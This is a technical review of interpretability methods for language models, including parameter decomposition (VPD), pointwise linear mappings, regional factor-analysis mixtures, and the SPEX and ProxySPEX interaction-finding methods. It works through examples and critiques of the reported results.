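*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), a report from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Like the SVD, VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices. But it also uses data, and the rank-1 matrices need not be perpendicular to one another. There can be more of them than the weight matrix has rows or columns, and which ones matter can change from one token to the next.

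A separate network estimates each component's importance, from 0 to 1, at each position in the text. If a component's importance is 0, removing all or part of it should not change the model's predictions much. Training rewards decompositions in which as few components as possible are important at each position and each component is important only rarely.

Removing any combination of the unimportant components should also leave the model's output unchanged. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would pass as unimportant in a test that only removes them together, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. Without the stricter rule, a decomposition could even contain a separate component for every training text and not reflect how the model works. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the program tries random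 ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 components, of which the decomposition used 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, were important at any one position. When they repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many components available, the number used hardly changed. This is an advantage over NPEFF, whose components split into narrower ones as their number grows.

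Some components span several attention heads, so an SVD of each head would divide them. In the second layer, one query component and one key component are important at nearly every position, and together they direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Attention to recent tokens fell sharply when Braun and colleagues removed this query component, but not when they removed any other query component in the layer.

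Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raises the model's cross-entropy loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which was the original model's loss after about 12% of its training. Braun and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP using a few active features at a time. VPD gave lower losses for the same number of active parts, but it had no clear advantage when they trained both methods on the same objectives.

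The search for harmful combinations exposes a larger weakness. After 20 steps of searching, removing supposedly unimportant components gives a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions. After 320 steps the divergence is 40.2, and the predictions no longer resemble the original ones. Braun and colleagues do not know how much resistance to such a search is enough. They argue that requiring complete resistance may be too strict, because a search can combine many small, accidental effects that would never occur together in practice.

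An example from Braun and colleagues shows that a short explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the fewest components that could produce this prediction, without searching for combinations of the other components that would disrupt it, and found six. Four form a path that carries information about gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. With only these six, the probability rises to 0.895, but partly restoring the omitted components could push it below 0.0005. This is possible because the six components produce "her" but do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

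When they included the search, they needed 150 components, and even then the worst combination lowered the probability to 0.443. They think the same problem affects much of the research that uses masks to find the important parts of a network. Ahmad and colleagues chose their masks without such a search, so the problem may well affect those masks too. Removing a component completely might preserve the pronoun even if removing half of it would not.

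Braun and colleagues also graphed how strongly the 150 components influence one another. They calculated these influences from gradients, so the graphs describe the effects of small changes around one prompt and could not reproduce the model's output by themselves. How the components combine inside the activation functions is still mostly unknown.

To test whether the components are useful, Braun and colleagues edited one by hand. This component becomes active on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but not on colons elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with one that favours the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. Standard fine-tuning with 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the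 edit close to the emoticons but more in the rest of the text. They say they chose emoticons because the model had components devoted to them, so the result may not carry over to behaviour that depends on hundreds of components at once.

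## A separate linear map for each input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) converts a whole language model, including its nonlinear steps, into a set of matrices that reproduce the model's output for one text almost perfectly. Each new text needs a new set. By comparison, an SVD of the weights leaves out the nonlinear steps between the matrices, and the exact description of a bilinear layer covers only that layer. Golden's matrices have a few strong directions, which often match plausible next words. But the matrices do not reliably predict how the output would change if the text changed, and it is unclear whether anyone can combine the matrices for many texts into a general summary.

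### Holding the nonlinear steps fixed

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, the token's input embedding. It computes the next token's logits from its final internal vector, the output embedding. Between the two, each nonlinear step multiplies a vector by a quantity that depends on the text. Fixing that quantity at its value for a particular text makes the step linear.

Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of the vector's own size, so Golden holds the divisor fixed. In an MLP, each hidden unit is multiplied by a gate, a nonlinear function of the input, and he holds the gate fixed. Attention adds up vectors from earlier positions, using weights that come from a softmax, and he holds these weights fixed. The layers have no constant terms, so only matrix multiplication and addition remain. Combining them leaves one matrix J for each input embedding x:

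output embedding = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ.

He computes the matrices with ordinary gradient software, set to treat the gates, attention weights and divisors as constants. The relative error is below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit arithmetic. The method worked on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and on several other open models. The calculation takes about ten seconds for an eight-token text on Llama 3.2 3B.

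The result is much larger than the output it reproduces. Embeddings in that model have 3,072 entries, so eight tokens need eight 3,072 × 3,072 matrices. These contain about 75 million numbers in total, while the output is a single vector of 3,072 numbers.

### Why an exact match is weak evidence

The tiny error confirms that the calculation is correct, but it reveals nothing specific to language models, because every function, however nonlinear, has an exact linear map for any single nonzero input. For any such input x and any output y, the rank-1 matrix yxᵀ/(x·x) maps x to y exactly. Golden's matrices are more interesting than this one because they are calculated from the steps the network itself takes from input to output.

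Even so, the network does not determine them uniquely. When a hidden unit multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the analyst has to choose which one to hold fixed. For example, the layer from the previous section computes x₁ times x₂. At the input (1, 1), holding x₁ fixed gives the map (0, 1), which attributes the whole output to x₂. Holding x₂ fixed gives (1, 0), which attributes it all to x₁. Both maps reproduce the output exactly. In Llama's MLPs, Golden fixes the factor that contains the activation function and lets the other vary, but one could also do the reverse.

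### A gate and its slope

The matrices also differ from the ordinary derivative, which describes how the output responds to a small change in the input. A unit with one input shows the difference:

f(x) = x · g(x), where g(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The gate g rises smoothly from 0 to 1. This function is called Swish, and Qwen 3 uses it. Holding the gate fixed gives a map that multiplies the input by g(x). The true slope has another term, because changing x also changes the gate:

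slope = g(x) + x · g′(x).

| Input x | Output f(x) | Fixed gate g(x) | True slope | True slope times x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.18 |

The fixed gate times x equals the output in every row, but it can be badly wrong about how the output changes when x changes. If x rises from −2 to −1.9, the output falls by about 0.009, as the true slope predicts, whereas the fixed gate predicts a rise of 0.012. Normalisation has the same problem. Doubling a vector before normalising it leaves the result unchanged, because the divisor doubles too, but a map with a fixed divisor predicts that the result will double.

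Golden shows that the ordinary derivative times the input does not reproduce a model's output, as in the last column of the table. The derivative is meant to predict the effects of small changes, as the gradients and susceptibilities in earlier sections do. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* generalises the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at a point, to split a model into explicit paths from input to output and a remainder, which is whatever the chosen paths miss. A map with fixed gates has no remainder, because the gates already account for everything nonlinear.

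### Linear at a point

A globally linear model would use the same matrix for every text. Some image networks come closer to this than language models do. Their activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so every gate is either 0 or 1. Small changes to an image usually leave all the gates unchanged. If such a network also has no constant terms, a single matrix gives the exact output for every image in a region of similar images, and that matrix is also the network's ordinary derivative there.

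The gates and attention weights of the language models change smoothly, so no such region exists. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, but the published version describes the models as "pointwise linear". Golden acknowledges that the matrices are accurate only for the exact input and become very different a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language, because real inputs are always embeddings of tokens and never points in between.

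That argument removes the need to study tiny changes, but replacing a word is a large change. Suppose we replace "Marin" with "Oakland" in "The bridge out of Marin is the". The new name alters attention weights and gates at later positions, so the matrices for the unchanged words change too. The only reliable way to find the new prediction is to run the model again.

### A few strong directions

Golden computes the SVD of each token's matrix and measures its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. A stable rank of 1 means the matrix has only one component. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so the leading component accounts for roughly 99% and 94% of the sum, respectively. Matrices for later tokens have a higher stable rank in Qwen than in Llama.

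He concludes that a few components can approximate the entire computation. As with weight matrices, this doesn't follow from the singular values alone, because the input may be nearly orthogonal to the strongest input direction. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1, which gives a stable rank of 1.01. If the input's dot products with the two input directions are 0.05 and 1, the components contribute 0.5 and 1 to the output, so the one with the smaller singular value contributes twice as much. The problem is easier here because the input is known, so one could rank the components by how much they contribute to the output.

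The low rank may also have little to do with what the model has learned. When many matrices are multiplied together, the singular values of the product tend to spread apart, even if the matrices are random. Golden finds that the stable rank of the map from the input to each layer's output falls with depth, which fits this explanation as well as his own. An untrained model with the same design would be a useful comparison, but he does not report one.

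To interpret the components, Golden lists the tokens closest to their input and output directions. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to "most" and "first", and the input directions to variants of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with some apparently unrelated tokens. Qwen 3 14B predicts "only" for the same text, and "only" is also the top token for the leading component of the first token's matrix in a late layer. Smaller components in that layer decode to "coast" and "route", or to "Kuwait", "Nile" and "Edmonton". Golden describes the last group as places with notable bridges, but "place names" would fit just as well.

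A match between the leading component and the likely next words follows partly from the algebra. If a token's matrix is nearly rank 1, its contribution to the output lies close to a single direction. If that token also contributes most of the output embedding, that direction must decode to much the same words as the output. The smaller components could therefore be more informative.

For 21 of the 100 phrases, both Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B had a leading component that favoured common continuations, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". For 38 phrases, Qwen's smaller components included related words in other languages, such as Chinese words for a bicycle, a vase and a window after "The broken". For 33 phrases, one of Qwen's smaller components consisted mostly of word fragments such as "ing" and "ness", which are hard to interpret as influences on the prediction.

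Golden also tried to use the matrices to change what a model writes. He computed them at an intermediate layer for the input "The Golden Gate", applied them to a new text and mixed the result into that layer's normal output. After "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B continued a sentence about visiting Arizona with a hike along the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.

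He takes these pilot results as evidence that the matrices capture meaning. However, a nearly rank-1 matrix adds some multiple of the same vector to almost any text, so the method may work much like the established technique of adding a fixed vector. In Llama, every text also starts with the same special token, so the first matrix multiplies the same embedding as it did for "The Golden Gate" and returns exactly the same vector.

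### Averaging the maps

Averaging the maps for many inputs could give a general summary, but the average can be inaccurate for individual inputs, as the gated unit shows. For the inputs −2 and 2, the gates are 0.12 and 0.88, which average 0.5. Multiplying by 0.5 gives outputs of −1 and 1, but the true outputs are −0.24 and 1.76. No other single multiplier has a smaller squared error on these two inputs, so the error comes from using one linear map for both.

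An average can still reveal something about a model. Researchers at Anthropic looked for directions in Claude's internal vectors by averaging linearised effects on the words the model might later produce. Patterns along these directions were smaller than others but affected performance on tasks that use information flexibly, such as naming either the capital or the currency of a country the model is already representing. When the researchers blocked these patterns, Claude still conversed normally but lost what they call higher-order cognitive functions. Most of its ordinary behaviour, including grammar and simple factual recall, did not depend on these patterns.

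An informal experiment suggests that different texts may not share a small set of directions. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (2024), the blogger tailcalled ran Llama-3-8B on a text and computed the SVD of the model's internal vectors from all layers. They then restricted each layer's updates to the leading directions and increased the number of directions until the text was as probable as before. One short text needed 1,886 of the 4,096 directions. Across four texts, the sets of directions overlapped about as much as random sets of the same sizes would. Across 1,291 generated texts, even the least-used direction was used for about half of them.

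tailcalled calls this a null result, and it has obvious weaknesses. Combining all the layers could hide patterns specific to one, and most of the generated texts were mathematics problems. Still, it is a reason for caution about Golden's claim that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces". A matrix from input to output can have a stable rank near 1 even if the layers in between need many directions to compute it.

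### Dividing the internal vectors into regions

A compromise between one linear description and a separate one for every text is to divide the inputs into regions and describe each region separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this for a model's internal vectors. They use a mixture of factor analysers, which approximates a vector x in region k as

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz.

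Here μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are a few directions in which its members vary, and z holds the vector's scores on those directions. The rest is noise, with a separate variance for each entry of the vector. The program learns the centres, directions and noise variances together by making the training vectors as probable as possible. It then calculates the probability that each vector belongs to each region.

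They trained 12 of these mixtures on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions and ten directions per region. Each mixture was trained on 100 million internal vectors from the Pile. The mixtures' squared error was roughly 30% lower than that of replacing every vector with the nearest centre found by a standard clustering method.

Some regions are broad. One covers genres of fiction, and its directions separate fantasy, television comedy and detective stories. Others are narrow, such as one for the word "National", whose directions separate sports leagues from government committees and historic registers. The directions within a region can be rotated without changing the fit, so only the space they span has a definite meaning.

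Wider themes often extend over several regions. A language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and labelled 61% as sharing a theme with at least one of them. For example, happiness, surprise and other emotions have their own neighbouring regions. A single global direction would miss this structure. But the regions do not reduce behaviour to a few dominant factors, because a mixture with 32,000 regions contains about 350,000 centres and directions.

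Shafran and colleagues also do not study or pool Golden's matrices. Their mixture groups vectors by position, while his matrices describe how the network transforms its input. Two vectors in the same region may still pass through different gates later in the network. To find out whether the regions help with pooling, one could average the matrices of a region's members and test the average on new members.

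### Do the regions help?

Shafran and colleagues tested whether their method can locate specific information inside a model. They replaced part of an internal vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. Three tasks concern a city's continent, language and country, and another the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For these tests, they trained smaller mixtures on the benchmark's own examples, and another program used labelled examples to select the relevant centres and directions.

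| Model and task | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Best supervised method (DAS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
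| Llama, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

The mixture beat PCA and sparse autoencoders on all the city tasks, but a single factor analysis, with one centre and one set of directions for all inputs, did as well as the mixture, so the regions may not be the reason. On answer position, the single factor analysis scored about 35%, against 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixtures. Shafran and colleagues take this gap as evidence that harder tasks need local descriptions.

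PCA complicates that conclusion because it also uses one set of directions for every input, yet it scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the mixture on Llama. The single factor analysis had only 25 or 50 directions, as many as one region of the mixture, so it may have failed because it had too few. Testing a global factor analysis with more directions would help show whether that was the reason.

The steering results are more favourable. Shafran and colleagues moved internal vectors part of the way towards a region's centre and had a language model rate the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the region's theme. The median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in Llama's earlier layer. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, and adding more regions did not consistently improve the results.

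They also report that 96% of a typical vector's reconstruction comes from parts that people can interpret, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. This comparison favours the mixture, which splits a vector into only two parts, a centre and an offset. Annotators judged the offset as a whole, even though it combines ten directions, but judged each of a sparse autoencoder's many features separately.

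The regions can only cover text like the training text. A vector from an unusual input may fit none of them, but the method still assigns it to the nearest region and reconstructs it badly. Adding regions improves coverage of the training text but may not improve the fit for unusual inputs.

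## Interactions between inputs

Holding a model's gates and attention weights fixed, as Golden does, hides how one word changes the effect of another. For example, "good" makes a film review more positive, but "not good" makes it more negative. This is an interaction, an effect of two or more inputs together that is not the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are common, and a table with few components can still contain many of them. They can make up half of a table even when its rank is the lowest possible. Some methods measure interactions directly, but they need thousands of model runs for a single prompt.

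### A rank-1 table that is half interaction

Suppose a model's logit for "this review is positive" depends on two words as follows:

| | Without "good" | With "good" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| With "not" | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lower row of logits is the upper row multiplied by −1, so the table has rank 1 and a single component reproduces it exactly.

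Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits the same table differently. It expresses a function of several inputs as the sum of an overall mean, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to an interaction among all the inputs. An input's main effect is the average output when that input has a given value, minus the overall mean. A pair's interaction is the average output when both inputs have given values, minus the overall mean and both main effects. If the inputs vary independently, these parts are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the total variance of the output.

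Here the overall mean is 0, and the other parts are:

| Words present | Logit | Main effect of "not" | Main effect of "good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "good" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The logits have a variance of 2. The main effect of "not" contributes 1 and the interaction contributes 1. "Good" has no main effect, because it raises the logit by 2 in half the cases and lowers it by 2 in the other half. An analyst who looked only at average effects would conclude that the model ignores "good".

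A table can also have rank 2 without any interaction. If "good" adds 2 to the logit and "fun" adds 1, whether or not the other word is present, the table has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 3), and its rank is 2. Rank is the smallest number of products of scores and loadings that sum to the table, whereas a table has no interaction if each entry is the sum of a row effect and a column effect.

The split also depends on how often each word occurs. Suppose "good" still occurs in half the reviews, but "not" occurs in only a tenth of them. The model and the rank are unchanged, but "good" now raises the logit by 1.6 on average and accounts for 47% of the variance, while "not" and the interaction account for about 26.5% each. If the two words also tend to occur together, the parts are correlated and their variances no longer sum to the total variance. The same problem arises when dividing credit between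 word frequency and 5-gram estimates.

### Which inputs a component can combine

In the "not good" table, the rows and columns both stand for words in the input, but in most behaviour matrices the rows are contexts and the columns are possible next tokens. Such a matrix does not show interactions among the words within a context, because each context is a single row. A PCA of centred logits subtracts the row and column means, which removes both main effects and leaves only the interaction between context and token. This interaction is the model's dependence on context.

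Golowich and colleagues' table of histories and futures is a partial exception, because both are parts of the text the model reads. Each component multiplies a history's score by a future's loading, so a few components can describe strong interactions between histories and futures. How the words within a history combine to produce its score is still an open question.

### Matching, in probabilities and in logits

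Some behaviour is easy to describe but has a high rank. Suppose a prompt names one of eight objects and the model should repeat it. A table of ideal probabilities, with a row for each named object and a column for each next token, has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its rank is 8 and its eight singular values are equal, so the best single component accounts for only 12.5% of the sum of squared entries. Every row and column has the same mean, so there are no main effects and all the variation is interaction.

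Logits can produce nearly the same behaviour with only two components. Number the objects from 0 to 7, place them at equal distances around a circle, and let the logit of token j after object i be

20 cos(2π(i − j)/8).

Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, this table is a sum of two products and has rank 2. The matching token has a logit of 20, and its two neighbours on the circle each have a logit of 14.1. After softmax, each neighbour is about 350 times less likely than the match, and the other tokens have negligible probability, so the match has a probability of about 0.994. The table of probabilities again has rank 8, and its largest component accounts for 12.6% of its squared size.

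An analyst would find eight patterns of almost equal size in a table of the model's probabilities, but two in a table of its logits. The contrast that Golowich and colleagues observed between the logits and probabilities of real models could arise in this way.

Keeping the rank this low requires larger logits as the number of objects grows. With 1,000 objects on the circle, neighbours are so close together that the logits would have to reach almost 300,000 to make the match as certain. A model with more dimensions can spread the objects out and use moderate logits, so the rank depends partly on how large the logits can be. Explained variance is also misleading here. Either of the two components alone reproduces half the squared size of the eight-object logit table, but a model with only one of them would favour the correct token for at most two of the eight objects.

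### Noisy parity

A table can also have low rank even when a single score depends on an interaction among many inputs. The standard example is noisy parity. A hidden rule selects some positions in a string of random bits. The model writes the string and then one final bit, which should be 0 if the selected positions contain an even number of 1s and 1 if the number is odd. The final bit is wrong with a fixed probability below one half. Changing any selected bit reverses the prediction, so the effect of each selected bit depends on all the other selected bits.

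Golowich and colleagues give a short proof that the logit rank is at most 2. The bits so far matter only through whether the selected ones contain an even or odd number of 1s, so each history of a given length has one of two possible rows. With centred logits, these two rows are exact opposites, so a single component is enough.

A network can produce the behaviour using a single number as its state. The state starts at 1, and each 1 in a selected position multiplies it by −1. Until the final prediction, the model gives 0 and 1 equal logits. If the error probability is 10%, the final logits are about 1.1 times the state for 0 and −1.1 times the state for 1, which gives the favoured bit a probability of 90%. The repeated multiplication by −1 produces an interaction among all the selected bits.

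Learning the rule from examples is much harder than carrying it out. With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ possible selections. If the rule selects ten positions, no group of nine or fewer bits has any correlation with the final bit, so a learner can't find the positions a few at a time. One could still find the rule by solving linear equations if the examples had no errors, but cryptographers assume that no efficient method exists in general when there are errors. Under this assumption, no efficient method can reconstruct every model of low logit rank from samples of its text.

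Someone who can request logits for chosen texts can easily find this rule with 101 requests, one for any string of 100 bits and one for each string that differs from it in a single bit. If changing a bit reverses the final logits, the rule uses that bit.

A parity component is hard to name. It fits perfectly, but the histories with the highest score have no visible property in common, since each bit is 1 in half of them (provided the rule selects at least two bits). Researchers name most components by reading the top examples, which would not reveal the rule here. Golowich and colleagues use parity to establish what low-rank models can do in principle and do not claim that real components resemble it. Still, double negation in ordinary language is a parity of two words, so a score that depends on a sentence's polarity would have the same problem to a small degree.

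### Expanding a prompt into interactions

Changing the input and watching the output works for more than parity. A researcher can take one prompt of n words, replace any subset of them with a placeholder, and record one number from the model each time, such as the logit for "positive". Let S be the set of words left in place and f(S) the number recorded. The Fourier expansion writes f as a sum over all groups T of words:

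f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

Each term is a parity function of a group of words T, so it keeps its size but changes sign whenever one word in T is hidden or restored. Its coefficient F(T) is the average of (−1)^|S∩T| f(S) over all 2ⁿ ways of hiding words, where S is the set of visible words and |S∩T| is the number of visible words in T.

For the "not good" table, F is 1 for "not", −1 for the pair, and 0 otherwise. When only "good" is visible, both terms are 1, and they add up to the correct logit of 2. These are the same parts that functional ANOVA gives. The two methods agree whenever each word is visible half the time, independently of the others, and each squared coefficient is then the variance of its part. Hiding words at random also removes the problem of words that tend to occur together, because each word is hidden independently of the others.

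Unlike an SVD, the expansion uses patterns that are fixed in advance, so two researchers who study the same prompt with the same placeholder would get the same coefficients, whatever else is in their datasets. But the choice of patterns still affects the interpretation. For example, one can also write the "not good" logit as the sum of 2 if "good" is present and −4 if both words are present. In this form, "good" has an effect of its own and "not" has none, which is closer to how a person would explain the sentence. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) chose the Fourier form for *SPEX* because small errors in the recorded numbers stay small in its coefficients. Converting to the other form is simple but can amplify those errors.

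### How SPEX finds the large terms

A prompt of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ Fourier coefficients, and about 75 million of them correspond to groups of exactly five words. Computing them all is infeasible. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few coefficients are large and searches for those.

SPEX starts by sorting all possible groups of words into 256 bins with a random rule. It chooses its masks to fit the rule, which lets it compute the sum of the coefficients in each bin without knowing them individually. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient. SPEX does this with three different rules, so that two large coefficients in the same bin under one rule will probably be in different bins under another.

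SPEX then has to work out which group a bin's large coefficient belongs to. It repeats the runs after switching a fixed set of words, hiding those that were visible and showing those that were hidden. This reverses a coefficient's sign if the set contains an odd number of the group's words. For the pair "not" and "good", switching "not" alone reverses the sign, while switching both leaves it unchanged. The signs from many such switches form a code that identifies the group.

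Small coefficients in the same bin can corrupt some of the signs. Kang and colleagues therefore take the switches from an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Once SPEX has decoded a group, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the other bins where it appears. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, and SPEX continues until it finds no more. Kang and colleagues' settings suit groups of up to about five words.

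### How much of the behaviour is interaction

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, using a small classifier called DistilBERT, and on two question-answering tasks, using a Llama model with three billion parameters. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations such as counting or sorting. For these two tasks, they recorded how likely the model was to give its original answer.

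They then predicted the output for 10,000 new random masks of each prompt. The table gives the average R² for the better of two additive methods (LIME and Banzhaf values, which assign each input a single score), for a fit that includes every pair of inputs, and for SPEX.

| Task | Length | Additive | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
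| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | – | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

When masks are random, the R² of the best additive fit is the share of the variance that comes from main effects. The researchers had far more masks than inputs, so the fits in the additive column should be close to the best possible. Interactions therefore account for roughly a third of the variance in the shorter film reviews and about 70% in the shorter DROP passages. An explanation that only adds up the effects of separate words would miss this share.

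SPEX recovers much of this in short texts but less in long ones. It reduces the unexplained variance from 32% to 7% for reviews of 32 to 63 words, but only from 41% to 29% for the longest reviews. Including every pair is slightly more accurate for HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, but SPEX still works at lengths where listing all the pairs takes too long. Its results are also compact, averaging 82 terms for the longest reviews, far fewer than the number of words.

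Some of the groups SPEX finds make sense to a person. In the HotpotQA dataset, human annotators marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one prompt of 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three annotated sentences. SPEX also recovered annotated sentences more reliably than two methods that list all interactions of up to three sentences.

Another test used a version of the trolley problem changed so that the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, Kang and colleagues found that both occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that it may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but one prompt isn't enough to tell whether the model had memorised the puzzle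 or overlooked the word "away".

One result was checked by editing the text. For the Llama model, many words in the puzzle's last sentence, a remark about not having stretched, counted against the correct answer. The remark is, if anything, a reason to answer correctly, yet removing it raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the sentence as a whole had a negative effect, but it does not test any particular interaction.

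### Using trees to reduce the cost

At the settings used for the table, SPEX needs about 21,500 model runs to reach this accuracy on a prompt with 12 to 36 inputs, and about 43,000 on one with close to 2,000. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many because it makes a further assumption about which interactions are large.

Researchers noticed that when a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups within it usually do too, such as the pairs within a group of three. To measure this, they listed the largest coefficients for a prompt, removed one word at a time from each group, and counted how often the smaller group was also on the list. The average was above 80% for both film reviews and image captions. They measured this only on a sentiment classifier and an image-text model, after running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, so the evidence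 that generative language models have the same structure is indirect.

ProxySPEX uses this structure by fitting decision trees to the model's outputs on random masks. A decision tree splits on one word at a time. For "not good", it would first split on whether "not" is visible, because that alone removes half the variance, and then split on "good" within each branch. The method adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and converts the sum exactly into Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

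Converting a tree takes only averages and differences. In the "not good" tree, the branch without "not" has outputs 0 and 2, which average 1, and the other branch has outputs 0 and −2, which average −1. The coefficient for "not" is half the difference between these averages, which is 1. The same calculation on the effect of "good" in the two branches gives a coefficient of −1 for the pair "not" and "good".

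Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, an additive regression that sets many effects to zero, on four tasks with up to 512 inputs. ProxySPEX's R² was about 15% to 25% higher on average, and it kept improving with more runs after LASSO had levelled off. ProxySPEX is about three times as fast as SPEX for film reviews and five times as fast for captions. This speedup is smaller than the reduction in runs because fitting the trees also takes time. For a 300-word review, the tests still used about 4,900 to 19,700 runs.

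Trees fit large interactions poorly when those interactions contain no smaller ones. In one simulation, Butler and colleagues used a sum of ten parity functions, each on a random group of five inputs, and ProxySPEX's trees fitted it poorly. Splitting on any single input doesn't reduce the error at the start, so a tree has no basis for choosing its first split. SPEX can in principle find such terms, because it identifies a group from its signs without needing any of its subsets. ProxySPEX takes less computation than SPEX, but it is worse at finding these interactions, which are the hardest to notice by other means.

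### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues also used attention heads, rather than words, as inputs. They switched off random subsets of the 96 heads in three layers of a Llama model with eight billion parameters, recorded its accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history, and used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep. On another 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets. Collecting the data took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

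This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the interactions led to better decisions on new questions. Butler and colleagues also found that interactions between heads in the same layer account for much more of the variation in the last three layers than in the first three. Part of the interaction within layers may come from their procedure. When they remove heads from a layer, they scale up the output of the rest, so removing one head automatically changes what the others contribute. But they did this in every layer they studied, so it does not obviously explain the increase with depth.

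### Half-erased text, sparsity and single prompts

The masks create a problem because they produce text that the model would rarely receive. If each word in a 300-word review has an even chance of being hidden, about 95% of masks leave between 133 and 167 words. The expansion therefore describes how the model responds to reviews with about half their words hidden. The R² values come from text masked in the same way, so they don't measure how well the expansion predicts the effect of removing one word from an intact review.

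Both teams partly addressed this with another test, in which they hid the few inputs that each method had picked as most influential and measured how far the output moved. SPEX beat the additive methods on long inputs, and ProxySPEX beat LASSO on all four tasks. The interactions are therefore somewhat useful for describing behaviour close to the original text, but the gap left in the text could also cause a large change. Replacing words with plausible alternatives would be a useful comparison, although the result would depend on the alternatives chosen.

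SPEX also relies on sparsity, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail when the output does not depend on a small number of large terms. This may be part of the problem with the longest film reviews, where 29% of the variance remains unexplained after tens of thousands of runs. That remainder could consist of many small interactions or of a few that SPEX missed. Both teams also caution that interactions are harder to interpret than single scores, and a list of 200 groups of words is a long explanation.

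For text, each expansion covers one prompt. The coefficient for "not" and "good" in one review can't be assumed to hold for the same words in another, where they may be far apart or refer to different things. Finding a general factor would require matching groups of words across many prompts, which neither team attempts.

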